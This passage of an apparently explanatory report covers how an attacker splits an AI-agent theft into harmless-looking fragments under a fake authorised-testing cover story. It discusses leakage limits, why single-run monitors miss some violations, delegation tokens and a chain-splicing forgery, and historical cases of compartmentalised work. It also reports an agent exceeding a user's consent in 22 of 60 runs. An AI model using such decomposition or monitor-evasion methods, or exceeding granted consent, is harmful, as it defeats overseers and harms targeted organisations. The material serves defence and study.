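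None of these results shows that protection is impossible. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem and using measures such as user monitoring and access control, which limits who can use particular tools and data. They didn't analyse safeguards that examine a model's internal activity.

### Information that leaks a little at a time

If a filter can't judge the whole from one part, a provider might instead limit how much each part gives away. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, define a measure for this. It compares an attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after using the model:

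leakage = confidence after × log(confidence after ÷ confidence before)

With natural logarithms, a rise in an attacker's confidence from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of about 2. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only about 0.02, because an attacker whose confidence is still below 1% has gained little of use.

The measure can put an upper limit on the total leakage from many replies. If a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from each reply to at most 0.1, the expected total from six replies is at most 0.6 plus a term for how much the replies depend on one another. That term is needed because dependent replies, like the six fragments, can reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals separately.

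Limiting leakage also makes a model less useful to honest people. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a safeguard that sometimes returns the model's answer and otherwise returns a blank. If the most revealing question would leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, the safeguard can return an answer only one time in five, even to an honest person whose question falls under it. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, whatever the safeguard, the model can't be very useful to an honest person, such as the retailer's tester, who wants to know nearly the same thing as the attacker.

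One experiment measured leakage on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. With one attacking model, splitting up the biology questions produced an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). The difference for chemistry was too small to be statistically reliable with that model.

To use the limit as a guarantee, a provider has to specify the forbidden questions, what attackers might already know, and the most replies an attacker could collect. An attacker with several accounts could exceed a limit applied to each account separately. The measure also covers only what an attacker learns, so it suits the retailer's database summary better than the file transfer, which does harm by moving the data.

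### Rules that need two runs to check

For some rules, even a complete record of one job is not enough to tell whether the rule was broken. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user has the same free times in two runs, but is busy with an ordinary meeting in one and a confidential interview in the other. If the assistant offers different times in the two runs, the reason the user is busy may have influenced what it disclosed.

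Neither run breaks the rule by itself, because in both the assistant offered a time when the user was free. A monitor that reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't flag either run, so it misses every violation of this kind, whatever model it uses. A monitor could catch these violations by comparing runs or by accepting false alarms, for example by blocking every disclosure after the assistant reads something private. But *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that a company can tolerate few false alarms.

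Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as monitors. The models approved almost every action when they judged them one at a time, but flagged the violation when they received both runs together. None of the six safety systems in their survey compares runs. If an assistant's answers vary by chance, a difference between two runs may be due to chance too, so comparing them gives only statistical evidence.

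The proof concerns what an agent discloses, not what the person behind it wants, so it doesn't show that an attacker's purpose is undetectable. Other rules can also still be checked within one run, such as those requiring the agent to stay within its task, the user's consent and its delegated authority. In one experiment, an agent exceeded the user's overall consent in 22 of 60 runs, although each step was allowed. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that considered the steps' combined effect prevented every violation. Such checks need a record of what the user has permitted, which a fragment may not include.

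### The numbers that theory does not supply

Bayes' rule requires likelihood ratios and a base rate, which is the share of all jobs that are thefts. The table below keeps the six fragments and the strong fact from the first example and changes only the base rate.

| Odds of theft at the start | Probability after six fragments | Probability after the strong fact as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 10% | 98% |
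| 1 to 10,000 | 0.11% | 36% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.6% |

The same evidence could justify an immediate ban or barely justify further review, depending on how likely each goal was at the start. Ramírez and Geffner describe these starting probabilities as "assumed to be given", and in their experiments they treat all goals as equally likely. That works for a walk across a grid, but on the retailer's network it would make theft as likely as maintenance before any evidence is considered.

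Errors in the likelihood ratios also multiply. If six independent fragments each have a ratio of 1.2, their combined ratio is about 3, but if each has a ratio of 2, it is 64. An analyst with only a few known thefts to study might not be able to tell which ratio is right.

A provider could estimate the ratios by comparing accounts it has banned with customers whose work it has verified. But the banned accounts don't include the thieves it missed, who probably look more like honest customers, so the estimates would tend to overstate how strongly the fragments indicate theft. The ratios can also change after the provider measures them. Thieves who learn that a sign leads to bans have a reason to avoid it, and it may then be no more common in thefts than in honest work.

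## Technical standards for carrying identity and permission between agents

Proof that the retailer agreed to the test would distinguish the hired tester from the thief, but a subagent rarely has that proof. It usually can't tell who first requested the work or what that person was authorized to request.

Engineers are trying to fill this gap with signed records that travel with a request from one agent to the next. They are building on established standards for logging in to websites and sharing data between them, but most of the parts designed for agents are still drafts. The records can keep unauthorized agents out of a particular system, such as the retailer's servers, but they do much less to help a model judge what its work is for.

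### The confused deputy

Programs that act for other people caused trouble long before AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The same folder held the company's billing records. One customer entered the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it with debugging information.

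The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both Tymshare and the customer but no way to specify which it was using for a given action.

Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have chosen the billing file without having a capability for it, which the customer lacked.

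An AI agent can become a confused deputy in the same way. Suppose the retailer has an agent for its technical staff that can read every database. A shop assistant who isn't allowed to see customer records asks the agent to summarise them. If the database checks only the agent's login, it will release the records. A tool server with broad access creates the same risk if it accepts requests from many agents without checking who they work for.

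### Recording who delegated what

One remedy is to attach a token to each request. A token is a short digital record that its issuer signs with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose tokens for agents based on two common standards. OAuth 2.0 allows a user to give one service limited access to another, for example by letting an online calendar read bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is. Their design works as follows:

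1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or an employer's login service, which issues a token identifying the user.
2. The user registers the agent, which has a token of its own with a unique identifier and, if useful, a description of its abilities and limits.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends.
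4. The agent presents these tokens to a service, which verifies them before granting access.

The delegation token can also include a summary of the agent's goal, so a service could receive the purpose of the work along with the permission. South and colleagues suggest including the summary so that the service can direct the agent to useful pages. The signature shows who supplied the summary but not whether it is true.

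South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from limits on resources, such as one folder. Ordinary software can enforce a resource limit by checking the requested folder against a list. A task limit is harder to enforce because someone has to judge whether each action serves the task. They therefore recommend relying mainly on resource limits. A model would translate the user's plain-language instructions into exact rules, and the user would approve them.

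This makes permission enforceable but leaves out most of the purpose. A rule that lets an agent read the settings of two servers applies whatever the agent's owner plans to do with them.

### Token exchange and its record of actors

When a request passes through several services, each may need a different token for the next. In the standard method, a service sends the token it received to an authorisation server, which issues a new one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines this method. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published the document in 2020.

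The new token can express either impersonation or delegation. If the testing firm's orchestrator impersonates the tester, the retailer's server receives a token that identifies only the tester, and its log may not show that an agent did the work. With delegation, the token identifies the tester as the person represented and the orchestrator as the current actor. When the orchestrator hands work to a subagent, the next token can list the subagent as the current actor and nest the orchestrator inside as an earlier actor. The retailer could read the whole delegation chain from that token.

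But under the standard, services are to treat the earlier actors in the nested record as "informational only" and base access decisions on the token's main claims and the current actor. The standard also doesn't guarantee that each new token carries less authority than the last. Cancelling the tester's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the subagent's, because the standard creates no lasting link between them.

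The history can also be false even when the signature is valid. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a security analysis from February 2026, points out that the authorisation server checks the user's token and the actor's token separately. The standard doesn't require it to check that both belong to the same job. A compromised agent with access to tokens from different jobs could therefore obtain a properly signed record of a hand-over that never happened.

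In one of the analysis's examples, a hospital agent built to write radiology reports appears in a chain that begins with a cancer doctor, and might then gain access to that doctor's patient records. The argument rests on the text of the standard, not on a test of a running hospital system. Services that follow the standard wouldn't use the earlier actors to decide access, but organisations may still rely on them in audits. An investigator tracing an intrusion could then blame the wrong person.

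The standard already includes an optional claim that names who may act for a user, which an authorisation server can check before it issues a token. This check makes false chains harder to create but doesn't help if the named agent is compromised. An IETF draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), instead proposes a signed receipt for each visible hand-over, so a service can verify each step individually.

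### Tokens that holders can narrow

An orchestrator with permission to do six things should be able to pass on permission for just one. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes a design in which the holder of a token can create a narrower one without contacting the authorisation server. Niyikiza cites Hardy's confused deputy problem as one reason for the design, since the agent acts under a token made for the task instead of its own broad authority.

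Each token lists the tools an agent may use and the values it may enter in them. A derived token can keep or tighten its parent's limits, but it can't add a tool, allow a new value or expire later. It also contains a fingerprint of its parent, which prevents someone from attaching it to another job's chain. To use a token, the agent must sign each request with its own private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

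Earlier systems also let holders narrow what their tokens permit. Services that check one kind, called macaroons, need the same secret key used to create them, according to an IETF draft, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026). This is awkward when the retailer and the testing firm don't fully trust each other. Niyikiza's tokens use public keys, so the retailer can let others check tokens without letting them issue any.

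Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, prefers a central server that takes part in every hand-over. The server stores the user's passwords and access tokens, uses them on the agent's behalf and returns only the result, so the agent has no password to leak. The server can also cancel a whole chain at once. Niyikiza's tokens work when no central server is available, but the design has no way to cancel a single token, so it relies on short lifetimes. Sweeney recommends that the tokens that agents hold last 15 minutes, or an hour at most.

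### Two servers for five days

Suppose the retailer permits the testing firm to examine its web server and its database server for five days, and both companies use tokens like Niyikiza's. The retailer confirms the firm's identity and signs a token for the firm's orchestrator. The orchestrator then creates a narrower token for a subagent that will review settings.

| | Orchestrator's token | Subagent's token |
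|---|---|---|
| Signed by | The retailer | The orchestrator |
| Permitted actions | Read settings, check logins | Read settings |
| Targets | Web server, database server | Web server, database server |
| Expiry | End of day five | End of day two |
| Further hand-overs | One | None |

On day two, the subagent finds a mention of a payroll server in a settings file and asks to read that server's settings as well. The request goes to an enforcement point, which is ordinary software that the retailer has placed in front of the tool for reading settings. The enforcement point already has the retailer's public key, and it checks that:

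- the retailer signed the first token, and the orchestrator signed the second;
- the second token is no broader than the first, and neither has expired;
- the subagent has the private key that belongs to the second token;
- the second token permits the requested action on the requested server.

The first three checks succeed, but the last fails because the payroll server isn't among the targets. The enforcement point refuses the request, whatever reason the subagent gives. It uses the same checks to decide other requests.

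| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent reads the web server's settings on day two | Allowed | Both tokens permit it |
| Subagent checks logins on the web server | Refused | The orchestrator left this action out of the subagent's token |
| Orchestrator issues a new token that adds the payroll server | Refused when the subagent uses it | The new token is broader than the retailer's |
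| Orchestrator issues a new token on day six | Refused when the subagent uses it | The retailer's token has expired |

No model takes part in these checks, so the limit holds even if the subagent has no information about the contract or the orchestrator misinterprets it. Claude Code's permission rules work similarly, but the testing firm controls those on its own computers, whereas here the retailer sets the outer limit and enforces it with its own software.

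The check covers only requests that pass through the enforcement point. If the subagent can also run general commands, and the payroll server accepts connections from the firm's computers, the subagent could reach that server without presenting a token. The payroll server would need its own check to prevent this. The enforcement point also compares only names, and the tool has to connect each name to the right machine. If someone gave the web server's name to a different computer, a request to that computer would still pass.

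Niyikiza's tokens also don't limit how often an agent repeats a permitted action, or in what order it acts. *Provable Authority* (2026) partly addresses repetition with a protocol that keeps running totals and reserves part of the allowance before each action. Suppose the retailer allowed the firm to read a total of 1,000 customer records, and four subagents each asked for 300. Each request would look acceptable on its own, but the fourth would exceed the limit and fail. A check like this adds up separate requests without anyone having to work out their purpose.

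### What is adopted and what is still a draft

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless the writer renews it. A working group that adopts a draft agrees to develop it, but the draft becomes a standard only when the IETF approves it and publishes it on the standards track. Sweeney counts several dozen drafts about some part of agent identity or delegation. The OAuth working group changed its charter in June 2026 to cover agents that act for users.

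| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Published as a Proposed Standard, an official stage of the IETF's standards process |
| Identity and authorisation chaining between organisations | Approved for publication, according to Sweeney |
| Kasselman and colleagues' guidance for agents | Adopted by a working group, still a draft |
| Niyikiza's narrowing tokens | Individual draft, due to lapse on 17 December |
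| Sweeney's delegation server | Individual draft, due to lapse in January 2027 |
| MCP's newer authorisation rules | In the standard released in July |
| NIST's agent identity project | Planned |
| South and colleagues' delegation tokens | Research proposal |

The adopted draft began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which explains how to apply existing standards to agents and proposes no new protocol. Its writers work at companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta. By September, the IETF's group on identity for software had adopted the document and replaced it with its own version. Kasselman and colleagues leave the detailed mechanics of delegation to OAuth, and Sweeney and Niyikiza are trying to supply those mechanics.

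The retailer and the testing firm would also need to connect their separate login systems. The IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026) describes how to pass information about a user's identity and permissions from one organisation's systems to another's. Sweeney notes that it doesn't limit what each step may do, so the two companies would still need something like narrowing tokens to enforce the two-server limit.

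In January 2025, South and colleagues described the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as extremely useful but too limited for delegation, because it left out broader authentication and identity management. MCP's July 2026 release tightened authorisation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP, the program connecting to a tool server must now check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response includes that information. Credentials also remain tied to the authorisation server that issued them. Another MCP extension, now declared stable, lets an organisation centrally manage which tool servers its staff can use. These changes secure the connection between a program and a tool server, but they don't tell the server the purpose of a request for data.

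The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains OpenID Connect, addresses the same problems in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues. The paper covers agents that delegate to further agents, trust between organisations, and consent fatigue, in which people receive so many requests for approval that they stop reading them. Consent fatigue could weaken any design that relies on the user to approve each permission.

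The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out a draft concept for a project to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents and control their access. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk in November. The project was still only planned at that point.

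Several companies have introduced protocols for purchases by agents. *Provable Authority* describes one from Google that records the user's approval as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and one from Visa that authenticates agents to merchants. Purchases suit this approach because a merchant mostly needs to know the item and the price. A security test is harder to describe in a token because the same actions can be part of a repair or a theft.

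Evidence that the newer designs are secure is limited. Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, has a working implementation with automated tests, but in June it was still working on a formal proof of the most important rule, that authority never grows along the chain. Neil, a reviewer on the OAuth group's mailing list, objected that a broader parent token stays valid after its holder creates a narrower one. He asked what would stop the last agent from sending a parent token back to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator then used its full authority for the subagent, it would become a confused deputy itself.

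### What a valid token leaves unknown

An attacker who runs the whole chain can write every claim in it. The thief could invent a testing firm, sign a token in its name and pass narrower tokens to subagents, all with valid signatures. The retailer's enforcement point would still reject the chain, because it doesn't trust the thief's key. The models doing the work have no such protection, because the text they receive comes from the thief's harness and could include a report of a successful check that nobody made.

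Some commercial models already prompt for proof of permission but can't verify it from text alone. If the harness sent the retailer's token with each request, the model's provider could verify the signature and put the result in a part of the model's context that the harness can't write to. A hired tester could then give proof of permission that the thief couldn't imitate without a stolen key.

The provider would need a reliable way to check which company each key belongs to and who owns the servers named in the token. Until honest testers widely used such tokens, a missing token would be only weak evidence of theft. Even then, a token would cover only part of the work, because some tasks, such as sorting a list of servers, require no access to the retailer's network.

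Stolen credentials create a different problem because the identity in the token is real. Attackers have run campaigns using other customers' API keys, and agent tokens would be similarly valuable to them. Requiring the agent to sign each request protects against a thief who finds a token in a log, but not against one who has taken the private key or controls the agent's computer. Narrow permissions and short token lifetimes reduce what such a thief can do.

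Even when the authorized holder uses a token, it does not show that the holder's purpose is good. An employee of the testing firm could read the settings of both permitted servers and sell them to a criminal, and every request would pass. Niyikiza lists misuse within the permitted limits as a threat the design doesn't address, and recommends audit logs and behaviour monitoring to catch it. An intruder who gets in through a software flaw may not need a token.

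### The privacy cost of a traceable chain

Companies can also use the chain that lets investigators trace a thief to track other people. South and colleagues warn that identity providers such as Google could track an agent across many services, because each login passes through them. The provider would learn which services a person's agents use, even if it never saw what they did there.

Niyikiza's tokens are signed but not encrypted, so anyone who receives a chain can read which tools the agents may use and how they divide the work. If the testing firm sent its full chain to an outside tool company, that company might learn that the retailer was looking for weaknesses in its database server.

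Selective disclosure can reduce this drawback. South and colleagues describe signed credentials that let the holder reveal only the facts a service needs. The retailer's database server could confirm that an agent has permission to read its settings without learning the tester's name. A user can also have a different pseudonym at each service, so that services can't match their records by name. These credentials can work without a central identity provider, though they lack OpenID Connect's mature tools for tasks such as cancelling a token. South and colleagues think combining the two will often be the most practical choice.

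*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to delegation chains. The draft has options to disclose the full chain, part of it or only the current actor. But in the existing token exchange format, a chain shortened for privacy can look the same as a forged one. The February security analysis recommends replacing each removed step with a signed statement of the removal, so that a service would at least know about the gap.

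Selective disclosure also makes it harder to link requests. If the thief's agents use a different pseudonym at each service, no single service can use the pseudonyms to connect the requests. An identity provider that issued all the pseudonyms could, but it would then be able to see everyone's activity, which South and colleagues worry about.

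## What history shows about people who worked without knowing the purpose

Organisations gave people parts of a job without telling them its purpose long before software did the same to AI models. The usual method is compartmentalisation, which divides secret work into sections and keeps information about each section inside it. Under a rule called need-to-know, workers learn only the facts their own task requires, so only a few people at the top understand the whole job. Because workers wonder about what they haven't been told, organisers often give them a cover story, a false but believable reason for the work.

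An attacker's agent system can have the same parts: a script or planning model that holds the plan, subagents that each get a fragment of it, and a claim of authorised testing as the cover story. But unlike a model instance, the people in the historical cases could describe years later what they had noticed and guessed.

### The uranium workers at Oak Ridge

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Scientists rebelled against these rules. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, insisted on weekly talks there because hard problems required them, but this openness applied only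 inside the laboratory.

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, factories separated the explosive form of uranium from the common one. About 10,000 young women ran the separating machines, called calutrons, at the Y-12 plant, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. They watched meters and turned knobs to keep the readings steady. Ted Rockwell, who also worked at Oak Ridge, recalls in *The Y-12 Plant* that the operators heard only that they were making "some sort of a catalyst" for the war. The product was not a catalyst, but it was for the war, and that was what many of the women cared about.

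Patricia Hansard started at Y-12 when she was about 18. Workers needed a separate badge for each building, and she had several. In *Patricia Hansard's Interview*, recorded in 1965, she says that she could do any of the jobs and had watched the operation from beginning to end, but didn't know what the plant made until she heard about the bomb on the radio. "We didn't ask. We didn't pry," she says, explaining that they were helping the war and that nobody would have told them anyway. Several operators also remembered co-workers who suddenly disappeared from their jobs, often because they had been too inquisitive.

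Some workers did figure out part of the secret. A foreman with a crew of 50 women said in the oral history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project that he gradually learned what they were working on but not how anyone would use it. In the spring of 1945, a colonel ordered the foreman's crew to increase output and accept lower quality. The order suggested a deadline was near, but not what would happen then.

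Nobody counted how many workers guessed the purpose correctly, and people who have since learned it may misremember what they suspected at the time. The interviews are better evidence of how someone could see much of the process without recognising it.

Groves also worried that outsiders might combine harmless facts. In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he wrote that the project tried to keep such facts out of any publication that a knowledgeable reader might use to guess what was going on. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes an outsider who did combine such facts. Feynman's group at Princeton had been shipping crates of equipment to Albuquerque for weeks, and everyone was supposed to buy their train tickets at other stations. He reasoned that one ticket from Princeton wouldn't matter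 if everyone else followed the rule, so he bought his there, and the man at the station immediately connected him with the crates.

### Hazards and slow work

Feynman's recollections are also the best-known evidence that withholding the purpose caused problems. He says that Oak Ridge kept getting its uranium measurements wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, against the Army's wishes. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, unaware that doing so could be dangerous.

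The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. But it didn't know that a far smaller amount could start a deadly reaction in water. The scientists who knew this were at Los Alamos, and the Army's rules kept them from learning how the plant stored its material.

Los Alamos then sent Feynman to inspect the plant. He found that the danger was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. An officer wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that they couldn't follow the rules unless they understood the reasons for them, and the colonel in charge agreed. The staff then made their own calculations and redesigned the plant.

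The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that Feynman worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. The details rest on Feynman's memory alone, and he wasn't on Segrè's visit. He was also a practised storyteller whose stories tend to flatter him.

Feynman's other example comes from Los Alamos, where young soldiers ran punched-card machines that simulated the bomb's explosion. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Feynman got permission to tell them, and says they then worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. By his account, they had solved three problems in the previous nine months and solved nine in the next three.

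Laboratory records point to a smaller improvement. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) reports that the group had finished eight problems by the end of 1944, about nine months after the machines arrived. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) counts 12 problems from April to July 1945. The rate therefore rose a little more than threefold, from about 0.9 problems a month to 3.

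Other things had changed as well. The group had been using faster machines since November 1944, and in January 1945 Feynman took over from a supervisor who had become more interested in playing with the machines than in the work. Archer thinks Feynman's talk probably took place in April, after a month in which the group finished nothing. If Archer inferred that date from the output, the timing can't also be evidence that the talk caused the improvement.

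Still, the soldiers' inventions make Feynman's explanation plausible. At first, the cards for one problem went around the room while some machines stood idle. The soldiers gave each problem its own colour of card and ran up to three at once. They also realised that an error spread only to neighbouring cards, so they could recalculate a few cards instead of starting again. The first idea required mainly enthusiasm and the second some understanding of the calculation, and learning the purpose of the work could have increased both.

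Not knowing the purpose didn't always make people worse at their work. According to the National Park Service, the calutron operators outperformed scientists at the same controls, because the scientists overthought the adjustments and tried to fix problems themselves, while the operators called a supervisor. Calling a supervisor suited a job with steady routines and a supervisor nearby, but it would have been little help with a danger that the supervisors didn't know about either.

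### A ship with a false business

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used a cover story to hide the purpose of an entire ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. A Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank northwest of Hawaii in 1968, and the CIA decided to raise it from a depth of about 16,500 feet. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010) describes the agency's declassified history of the operation. In 1969 the CIA's director put all information about the operation in a special security compartment, restricted to a small group in the White House and the intelligence agencies.

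The CIA couldn't hide a 618-foot ship, so it hid the ship's purpose. According to the agency's account in *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pose as the owner of a commercial mining vessel. Deep-ocean mining was a particularly suitable cover because the industry was new and potentially very profitable, according to a 1974 memo quoted by Gizmodo. Presumably, few outsiders knew how a real mining ship should look or operate.

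Two Soviet naval vessels watched the work almost continuously for nearly 14 days in the summer of 1974. The salvage ship's crew stacked crates on the helicopter deck to prevent a landing and prepared to destroy sensitive material, but the salvage went on. Invention & Technology's *Top Secret* says that the Soviet observers didn't learn what the ship was doing. What they could see up close on the surface apparently fitted mining as well as salvage, so more days of watching would have helped only if the two jobs looked different from above. A monitor faces the same limit when a hired tester's actions look like a thief's.

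Aid and colleagues don't say how many of the builders and crew knew the truth. The cover story lasted until reporters learned of the operation from leaks and revealed it in February and March 1975.

Compartmentalising a project can also shield it from criticism. Tom Blanton, whose organisation obtained the history, complained that the people behind the project "only talked to themselves". Aid and colleagues cite a 1998 book that argues that the CIA never properly considered a Navy proposal to examine the wreck with a deep-sea submersible. Secrecy wasn't the only problem, though, because President Nixon approved the project even after several senior defence officials who knew about it recommended ending it.

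### Witting and unwitting students

The CIA secretly funded the US National Student Association from its early years until 1967. The agency called people who knew about the funding "witting" and everyone else "unwitting". *CIA Controls NSA*, a 1967 press clipping, says that only five or six officers and staff members a year were told, although the agency often supplied half of the association's annual budget.

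Karen Paget, who later wrote a history of the programme, was let in on its secret in 1965 because her husband was involved. The University of Colorado (2015) describes how she was driven at night to a CIA safe house in Washington and manipulated into signing a security oath. She was told the secret only after she signed, and breaking the oath carried a 20-year prison term. She says in *Karen M. Paget's Patriotic Betrayal* (The Page 99 Test, 2015) that this threat kept participants quiet even during the scandal that followed.

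The order mattered because recruits had to promise silence before they could judge what they were keeping secret. By contrast, the colleague who recruited Feynman to the bomb project told him the secret first, expecting that he would then feel he had to join. Feynman refused, but changed his mind after thinking about Hitler for a few minutes.

Unwitting members of the association did real work that also served the CIA. In The Nation's *The CIA's Student-Activism Phase*, the activist Tom Hayden says that the CIA recruited him through the association to write a pamphlet, and that he didn't know who was behind it. But the agency couldn't give political directions to people who didn't know it was there. According to the Hudson Institute's *War of Words*, unwitting conservatives and unwitting liberals were fighting over control of the association by the early 1960s, and neither side could win.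 The divisions also made those who knew about the CIA's role less committed to secrecy.

The secret came out because someone who knew it talked. In March 1966 the association's president, Philip Sherburne, broke his oath and told Michael Wood, its unwitting development director. According to *Spying on Students* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Wood was astounded, which suggests that even a senior employee hadn't worked it out. Wood exposed the arrangement, and the magazine *Ramparts* made it public early in 1967.

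### A killing presented as a prank

Prosecutors said that on 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. He died within about 20 minutes. The women, Siti Aisyah of Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong of Vietnam, said they thought they were filming a prank for a television show, according to DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2017).

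Their lawyers said the women were prepared gradually. A friend introduced Doan to a "Korean man" who wanted to make a funny video, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kim Jong-nam murder suspect explains how North Koreans recruited her*. Her lawyer told the court that she practised at an airport in Vietnam two weeks before the killing, Radio Free Asia reported. Siti met a suspected North Korean agent known as "James" in January, and he paid her for several pranks over the following weeks, according to The Sun's *Kim Jong-Nam murder suspect 'hired for multiple pranks'*.

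If this account is true, the organisers hid the purpose by presenting the act as another prank, so they didn't need to divide it into pieces. Each woman could see the airport, the man and what she was doing to him. The earlier pranks made the story believable because nobody had been hurt in them. This time, the substance on the women's hands and the identity of the target were different. The purpose became clear only after he died.

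Prosecutors argued that the women knew what they were doing. According to The Columbian's *Video of fatal attack on Kim Jong Nam shown at women's trial*, prosecutors showed security video of Doan clasping Kim's face from behind and both suspects hurrying away. Hurrying away is weak evidence on its own, since someone playing a prank on a stranger might also run. In 2019 prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Siti, and Doan pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing injury. Both went home, and no court reached a final verdict on whether they had known.

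### The innocent agent in criminal law

Courts have long dealt with people who commit crimes through someone who doesn't know they are taking part in one. The law calls the unknowing person an innocent agent. For example, a poisoner might give a nurse a bottle of poison labelled as medicine, and the nurse might give it to a patient in good faith. The nurse lacks the guilty state of mind that murder requires, so the law treats the poisoner as the murderer, even though the poisoner never touches the patient.

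Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, explains that the instigator is the perpetrator, not an accessory (someone who helps another person commit a crime). The nurse has committed no crime for the poisoner to help with. In *State v. Hunkins*, an 1895 case about a fraudulent property sale, a Wisconsin court gave a practical reason for the rule. Without it, a dishonest seller could escape the law by having an innocent person sign the deed.

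An innocent agent may understand the act itself very well. In the Virginia case *Bailey v. Commonwealth*, police officers returned fire from a man named Murdock and killed him. Bailey, who was at home two miles away, argued that the officers were the immediate perpetrators. The court replied that a person who commits a crime through an "innocent or unwitting agent" counts as a principal, or main offender. The officers knew they were shooting, but that didn't make them part of Bailey's crime.

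According to Australia's Attorney-General's Department, the doctrine applies under the federal criminal code only if the act would have been an offence had the instigator done it personally. Some offences can be committed only by public officials, so an outsider who tricks an official into doing the forbidden act may fall outside the rule. *Common Sense, Innocent Agency and Causation*, a reply to Williams, objects that the doctrine stretches ordinary language and argues that the law on complicity already covers the cases that need it.

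The doctrine mainly shows that the retailer's thief remains fully responsible for the crime after dividing up the work. A court might not need the doctrine, because it could treat the software as a tool the thief used to commit the theft. The doctrine also determines only who is guilty, and doesn't address whether the agent, human or model, should have noticed something or asked.

### How far the comparison with models goes

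People usually have more ways to discover a hidden purpose than a fresh model instance does.

| Source of clues | People in these cases | A fresh model instance |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The foreman learned about his work over months | Only what the harness puts in the context |
| Colleagues | Sherburne told Wood | Other agents, if the harness allows messages |
| Surroundings | Feynman found more boxes behind a wall | Files and tool results that it can open |
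| Knowledge of similar work | Hansard had high-school chemistry | Broad knowledge from training |

Knowledge can make up for a narrow view. Hansard saw the whole process and didn't recognise it, while Segrè noticed a danger from one container. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Segrè already knew about the bomb, but Hansard would probably have learned much more from the same tour if she had known as much physics as he did. A model has been trained on a wide range of text about computer networks and intrusions, so it may recognise a common reason for a request to check a batch of logins when a newly hired clerk would not.

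That advantage disappears if the fragment is general enough. In March 1944, before the punched-card machines arrived, Los Alamos tested its method with people at desk calculators. One person only added, another only multiplied and another only cubed, and each passed the result along on a card. Even a Nobel laureate could not have inferred a bomb from a number to cube. Lewis reports that Los Alamos used a similar separation for calculations done in New York, where staff mailed the results without labels and Feynman carried the labelled copy himself. The retailer's server list reveals little more than a bare number would.

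Memory can also mislead people. If the defence lawyers were right, the women in Kuala Lumpur thought the attack was another prank partly because they remembered the earlier ones. A new model instance has no memory of earlier tasks, but an attacker can write a reassuring history into its context.

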